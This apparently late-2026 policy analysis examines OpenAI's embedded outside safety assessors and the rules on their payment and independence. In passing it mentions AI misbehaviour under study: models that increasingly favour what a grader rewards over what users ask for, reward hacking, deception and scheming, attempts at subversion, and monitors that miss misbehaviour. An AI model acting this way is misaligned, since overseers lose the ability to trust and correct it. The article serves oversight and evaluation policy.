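Even without a fee, Apollo would have a tie to OpenAI, because the two have done joint research on scheming. They found that as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on, models can increasingly favor what a grader will reward over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want.

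This history should help Apollo's team know where to look. But Apollo and OpenAI tested anti-scheming methods together, and if OpenAI used any of them on the models now under assessment, Apollo would partly be judging its own research.

### Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, so it should end in mid-January 2027. Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests more than its models, looking at how well the alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

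If those tests are poor, results that mean very little could reassure OpenAI and anyone who reads its system cards. Six weeks may be enough to find serious gaps in a selection of tests. Transluce has much less time than Apollo, but its job is also narrower.

Its staff get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also read many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its systems are safe. They can run some of their own tests on the models and compare the results with OpenAI's.

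Like Apollo, Transluce controls the text of its report but must let OpenAI request redactions of non-public information. It can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It has also promised to publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI approved it. This would show readers how OpenAI uses its control over access, which outsiders usually can't see.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Suppose OpenAI's tests work well on its released models but miss deception in a newer one that only its employees use. Transluce could publish the finding about the released models but not the one about the newer model. It has already disclosed the ban, but readers couldn't tell whether the ban had hidden anything alarming.

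Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management. It can also take concerns to the committee directly. This is a safeguard if the committee is willing to act on what it reads, but it doesn't help the public in the meantime.

The people Transluce sends also need OpenAI's approval. OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those grounds don't include being too critical, but a company that wanted to reject a critic could probably find a security reason.

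The two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. Although Transluce isn't charging, it has something like a repeat-business incentive, because a blunt report in January could put the larger assessment at risk.

### METR and Goodfire

METR has the most open-ended assignment. It will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misaligned behavior, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run and read records of what the model did in training.

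Within that run, METR decides what to look for and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. Apollo has four fixed claims to assess, so it is easier to tell afterwards whether it answered them. METR's freedom is more useful for finding problems that nobody thought to put in an agreement. OpenAI chose the run, but it chose its largest, which is not an obvious choice for a company trying to keep an assessor from finding problems.

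OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would examine how well OpenAI's monitoring detects misbehavior. It would build on the three-week exercise that METR described in October.

Goodfire's work has a different purpose, which is to help OpenAI monitor training, trace faults and correct them. The company specializes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity to work out what the model is doing and why. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

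Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work and was happy that OpenAI was getting the help. Both reactions seem right. If Goodfire finds a fault and OpenAI fixes it, the model improves whether or not Goodfire is independent. But Goodfire's work shouldn't count as a fourth outside check on OpenAI's safety claims, even though OpenAI announced four outside assessors.

Goodfire's position also shows that rules about testing fees don't cover other financial conflicts of interest, which can be much larger. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to remain independent, but its owners could change their minds, and a sale at that price would be worth far more to them than any plausible testing fee.

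### Employee-like access without the employees

Critics soon compared the pilot with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees.

Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Von Arx objected that employees are the people who tell an assessor what it is missing. She also pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. Those messages would be useful in a way that interviews aren't, because people wrote them without an assessor in mind.

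Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. They know what the company's safety researchers can see, so they are well placed to judge whether the outside assessors have similar access.

Transluce, one of the assessors, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo, another assessor, said before the pilot ran into trouble that the terms fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes.

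Responding to NPR, OpenAI said that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

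This is a reasonable defense of starting small, since a company that has never had outside assessors in its training runs will make mistakes, and some of its secrets would be dangerous if they leaked. But it does little to justify the gap between the pilot and the pledge, because Altman promised employee-like access in September, when there were no standards either.

The rules on talking to employees came soon after OpenAI fired three safety researchers. On October 9, just over five weeks before it announced the pilot, the company said it had fired them for a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the firings were not about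 safety concerns or speaking out.

The public can't tell who is right about that. But whatever the real reason for the firings, anyone at OpenAI deciding how frankly to talk to an outside assessor will probably remember them. An approved list therefore has some value, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. Someone who isn't on the list and is worried about a training run can't discuss it with Apollo's team without OpenAI finding out, and that may be enough to keep them quiet.

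### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Meinke complained that OpenAI had limited Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training. According to Faisal, Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterized "the initial access" that OpenAI intended to give. Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

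The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Chen's statement leaves room for access that started narrow and would grow. Meinke complained that OpenAI regarded the narrow access as the full scope. Apollo's two-stage plan makes some early limits unsurprising, but OpenAI's announcement had promised multiple models and checkpoints for the first stage alone.

Nightingale sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced, and that the announcement fell short of Altman's pledge. Nightingale thought Apollo couldn't assess the agreed claims with the access it had.

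That judgment is hard to dispute if Meinke described the scope correctly. Three of Apollo's four claims are that training doesn't reward subversion, tests don't bring it out, and models haven't tried it. One counterexample would disprove any of these, but supporting them takes a wide search.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a narrow search can establish. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one of a training run's ten stages rewarded subversion. Apollo examines one stage, chosen at random, with a perfect test and finds nothing. The chance that the run contains such a stage falls only from 30% to about 28%. If Apollo examined nine stages and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 4%.

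If OpenAI chose the stage, a clean result could mean even less. Apollo could still publish a careful and honest report on the part it saw, and someone who read only the headline might think Apollo had cleared the model.

The pilot matters to OpenAI beyond a single report because the company offers outside assessors as an alternative to government-led oversight. It has resisted such oversight on the ground that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models, Faisal reports. Asked about Meinke's comments, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had "walked the walk" on safety. She was defending its record in general, so her answer doesn't settle what Apollo will be allowed to see. OpenAI and Apollo were still in talks as of December 5.

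The episode is some evidence in the argument about fees. Apollo usually charges developers, and it criticized OpenAI in public while its team still needed the company's cooperation. If OpenAI is paying for the work, the payment didn't prevent the criticism. But Chen's irritation suggests that an assessor can annoy its host just by describing its own working conditions.

### Whether payment explains the differences

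The terms of the four agreements don't consistently favor paid or unpaid assessors. Apollo, which usually charges, has the longest stated stay and plans two public reports. Transluce, which isn't charging, has six weeks and can't publish anything about internal-only models. METR also doesn't charge, but it has more freedom than Apollo to choose its own questions.

Apollo and Transluce also have similar redaction rights. OpenAI can ask both to remove confidential material, and both can tell readers how much the removal affected their conclusions. If a fee had reduced or increased Apollo's freedom to publish, a difference should have appeared in these clauses.

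The nature of the work explains more. Apollo needs several months because its claims cover training, testing and internal use, while Transluce can review a selection of tests in a few weeks. METR needs freedom because it is looking for failures that OpenAI doesn't know about. Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers because they will make the repairs, and they would presumably be its main audience even if it were unpaid.

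That reading is plausible, but four cases can't prove it. Even a clear pattern, such as two unpaid testers getting better terms than two who charged, could arise by chance. There are only six ways to pick two testers out of four, so the unpaid pair would get the best terms one time in six if OpenAI assigned terms at random.

The four assessors also differ in much more than payment. METR's reputation and its earlier work inside OpenAI may have strengthened its bargaining position. Apollo brought years of joint research. Payment is also related to the task, since fees draw testers toward work that clients will buy. Even if Goodfire's terms were the most favorable to OpenAI, nobody could tell whether that was because it is a business or because it does work that businesses tend to do.

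OpenAI chose all four assessors, which limits the comparison more than their small number does. It may have passed over testers, paid or unpaid, who wanted more freedom, and others may have turned it down. Agreements with those testers would be the most informative comparison, but there are none to examine.

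## What standards and laws say about payment

OpenAI chose its own assessors and published the protocols they work under. Testers, regulators and lawmakers have drafted rules that would leave developers less freedom. Most of these rules let a developer pay its assessor, but they differ on what other ties the two may have and on whether the assessor's funding is protected if its findings are unfavorable.

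### The open letter on embedded evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, 2026, six days after Altman promised employee-like access. It sets minimum conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer, and two of those conditions concern money.

One condition is that evaluators be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, frontier AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment or reward may depend on what it finds.

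The signatories objected to "other" business, so they evidently accepted that the evaluation itself could be business. A flat fee breaks none of these rules. That was probably deliberate, since the signatories include Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, which charges AI companies, and Charles Foster of METR, which doesn't. Both signed in a personal capacity.

The other condition about money is that developers must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The signatories want protection from retaliatory lawsuits and "funding mechanisms" that give evaluators confidence that they will keep their funding.

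This goes further than a ban on contingent fees. Suppose a developer pays $500,000 for an evaluation, regardless of the result, and then hires a friendlier evaluator the next year. The fee wasn't contingent, but the first evaluator still lost money because of its findings. A developer could prevent this by committing to several years of payments in advance, or the evaluator could rely on other income. The letter doesn't specify a mechanism, but it addresses the incentive to win repeat business, which Apollo's four limits on fees don't.

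Some of the letter's other conditions would help readers judge whether a fee influenced an evaluation. Evaluators should disclose the "broader terms of the evaluation", which presumably include any payment. Developers should bring in several evaluators and let them report where they disagree, which would make a lenient one easier to spot. But the letter is not binding, and its signatories call for someone to codify and enforce conditions like these.

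### The AEF-1 standard

The Forum already had a more detailed standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the standard dates from December 4, 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. AEF-1 covers outside evaluations in general and includes a checklist. The open letter cites three early adopters: Transluce, for an evaluation concerning mental health; METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report*; and the biosecurity group SecureBio, in its principles.

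The standard's main condition on money is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). A paid tester can meet this condition, because few people would consider an ordinary fee to be control. The condition covers only control that the developer exercised, but a developer that provides most of a tester's income may have power over the tester without needing to give orders.

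AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses people who have just left a developer, recently consulted for one or are waiting for a job offer. Conflict-of-interest policies in science normally look further back, and the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples:

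- One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote Transluce's mental health report, which evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.
- A former OpenAI employee who joined METR is credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the former job.

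Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures about the job talks, so METR apparently told its readers more than the question required. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts might also cover all three cases. But the checklist doesn't prompt testers to mention them, so a less careful tester could leave them out and still appear to comply. The Forum could fix this by adding a few words about past jobs and pending offers.

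Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. His example is Goodfire. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in 2026. If Anthropic still holds those shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but wouldn't stop it from assessing OpenAI. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's investment could tempt a tester to be too harsh, whereas the usual worry is that fees make testers too lenient.

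The open letter is stricter and rules out ownership by any frontier AI company, but it is less clear on whether a minority stake counts as ownership. Two American heart associations have a more precise rule for their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI tester could similarly let someone with a conflict of interest help run the tests but not write the conclusions.

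Bak-Coleman also complains that donors to evaluators can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that AEF-1 can't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. Better disclosure would address the donors' stakes but would do little about the influence of future access, because readers already know that testers want to be invited back.

### Apollo's and OpenAI's principles

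OpenAI published its principles for outside assessments four days after the open letter, and Apollo Research published its own eight days after that. Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and then report publicly. Apollo based many of its principles on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries and calls them a minimal starting point.

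An evaluator asked for general impressions can soften its report by choosing which ones to emphasize. This is harder when it has to test specific claims. If asked whether training rewarded subversion, for example, it has to answer or admit that it couldn't. However, a developer may offer only the claims it expects to pass testing.

OpenAI's request for time to fix problems before publication is only partly consistent with the open letter. The signatories accept temporary redactions to protect security, public safety, privacy, customers' information and intellectual property, but not to delay an embarrassing finding.

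OpenAI, which buys testing, and Apollo, which sells it, mostly agree on payment. Both accept fees but reject contingent ones. OpenAI's pilot went beyond AEF-1's employment question by including cooling-off periods.

### Illinois requires the developer to hire its auditor

Illinois is the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, the requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The developer must then retain an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

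The developer chooses and pays the auditor. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, the auditor can't share any financial interest with the developer except payment for the service, and that payment can't depend on the audit's results. The developer must also give the auditor the access it reasonably needs.

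In Illinois, the audited company therefore selects the auditor and pays it directly. Gujarat's old pollution audits had both of these features until researchers there replaced them. A ban on contingent fees wouldn't have solved Gujarat's problem, because plants could reward leniency by hiring the same auditor again. Depending on how a court read "results", the ban might even rule out one of the remedies used in Gujarat, a bonus for auditors whose measurements matched an independent check.

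Illinois requires more in other ways. Skadden reports that auditors must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. The law also requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of audit reports. But Krywko found in September 2026 that the field had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit, so Illinois auditors may have to work out what "generally accepted" means.

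The auditor checks whether a large developer has met its obligations under the law. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these include publishing a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, putting it into practice and updating it every year. The audit doesn't necessarily test whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A developer with a weak framework could pass if the framework met the law's requirements.

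Several proposals would separate the payer from the tester. For example, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that frontier companies would pay into. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

### Europe plans to score evaluators

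The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that could spread across the EU. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which includes a role for independent external evaluators.

The AI Office, which checks compliance, is working out which evaluators should count as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the office proposed scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organizations attended, and some suggested criteria for scoring financial independence. The proposal is not final.

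The Commission wants evaluators to be free from the developer's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Read strictly, this could exclude anyone who depends on a developer's fees, and perhaps anyone who depends on its free tokens. With a score, a tester that gets 5% of its income from a developer could rank above one that gets 60%. But if the office combined skill and independence into a single score, a tester's skill could offset heavy dependence on one client. Separate scores would avoid this.

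A scoring system might also lead to an approved list of testers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers see EU Commission build 'network of evaluators'* that a network of evaluators might be used to draw up a shortlist of qualified reviewers for AI companies and the Commission to hire. Such a list could exclude incompetent testers and those with serious conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose the most lenient tester on it.

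Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the developer hasn't provided enough information, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this. The developer then has no say in who tests its model, and the experts don't need to please it to be hired again. This is similar to Gujarat's system of assigned auditors, except that the EU can use it when needed rather than every year.

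### What a badly designed rule could do

A law can get the payment rules right and still produce useless audits. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

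All three dangers could arise in Illinois. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, so a clean audit would show little about whether a chatbot gives harmful advice to a distressed teenager. A developer could still cite the audit as evidence that its products are safe, which would mislead people even if the auditor were honest and the fee had no effect on the findings.

Voluntary assessment gives developers even more control over the scope. Once AI companies had promised to admit outside evaluators, the question was how to make the results useful. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that admitting evaluators does not ensure that they produce evidence. Apollo's dispute with OpenAI illustrates how six people can spend four months inside a company and establish very little if they see only part of one model's training.

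Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar complaint about the White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, arguing that its independent assessments have a giant loophole and asking who audits the AI auditors. The article discloses that her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it could gain from a rule that required accredited assessors. Her argument may still be right, but people who propose rules for testers often have a financial interest in those rules.

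### Three hard cases

Most of these rules are easy to apply to a tester that a developer owns or pays by results. They are harder to apply to the arrangements testers have now or could soon have. The table shows how the main rules would probably treat three of these arrangements.

| The tester | Open letter | AEF-1 | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns most of its income from one developer | Allowed only if its funding would survive a bad report | Depends on what counts as financial control | Allowed if all the income is payment for the audit |
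| Also sells that developer software | Barred if the business is "significant" | A potential conflict to disclose | Apparently barred, whatever the amount |
| Takes no fee but needs free tokens | Allowed if the tokens don't depend on its findings | Depends on what counts as financial control | Unclear whether free tokens are a financial interest |

Suppose a tester earns $5 million a year, including $3 million in flat fees from one developer. No payment depends on a finding, but a blunt report could cost the tester 60% of its income. Disclosing that figure would help readers but wouldn't protect the tester. A two-year contract that the developer couldn't cancel over an unwelcome conclusion would offer more protection, although the tester would still worry about renewal. A reserve large enough to cover the lost fees for a year would give the tester time to find other clients.

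This kind of dependence may become more common as testing improves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessments should catch problems that a two-week test would miss. But a small tester that keeps a team inside one developer all year has fewer people for other clients, so a larger share of its fees will come from that developer.

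For a tester that also sells software, much depends on what counts as "significant". A $200,000 license would be a negligible expense for OpenAI but a fifth of the revenue of a tester that earns $1 million a year. A sale's share of the tester's income is the better measure, as it is for fees. If OpenAI bought a large subscription to Apollo's Watcher, Apollo would probably have to choose between selling to OpenAI and meeting the letter's conditions for evaluating it. Transluce also has a product, Docent, which analyzes the behavior of AI agents, so the Forum's chair could face the same choice if a developer became a major customer.

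The Illinois rule is simpler because it makes no exception for small sales. That would make it easier to enforce, but it could exclude a good auditor over a trivial subscription. Lawmakers may reasonably prefer the stricter rule, since a developer could otherwise split a large purchase into several small ones.

A tester that takes no fee but relies on free tokens can formally satisfy the ban on contingent payment and still be vulnerable to retaliation. If the developer cut off the tokens after a critical report, that would be the kind of retaliation the open letter opposes. But the developer could give another reason, such as a shortage of computing power, and an outsider would have trouble proving otherwise. The tester could ask donors to pay for its tokens, which would work for a public model, but it would still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased one.

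Illinois law requires a developer to give the auditor it retains the access the auditor needs, so the auditor doesn't have to rely on the developer's goodwill. The law gives no right of access to a tester that nobody has hired.
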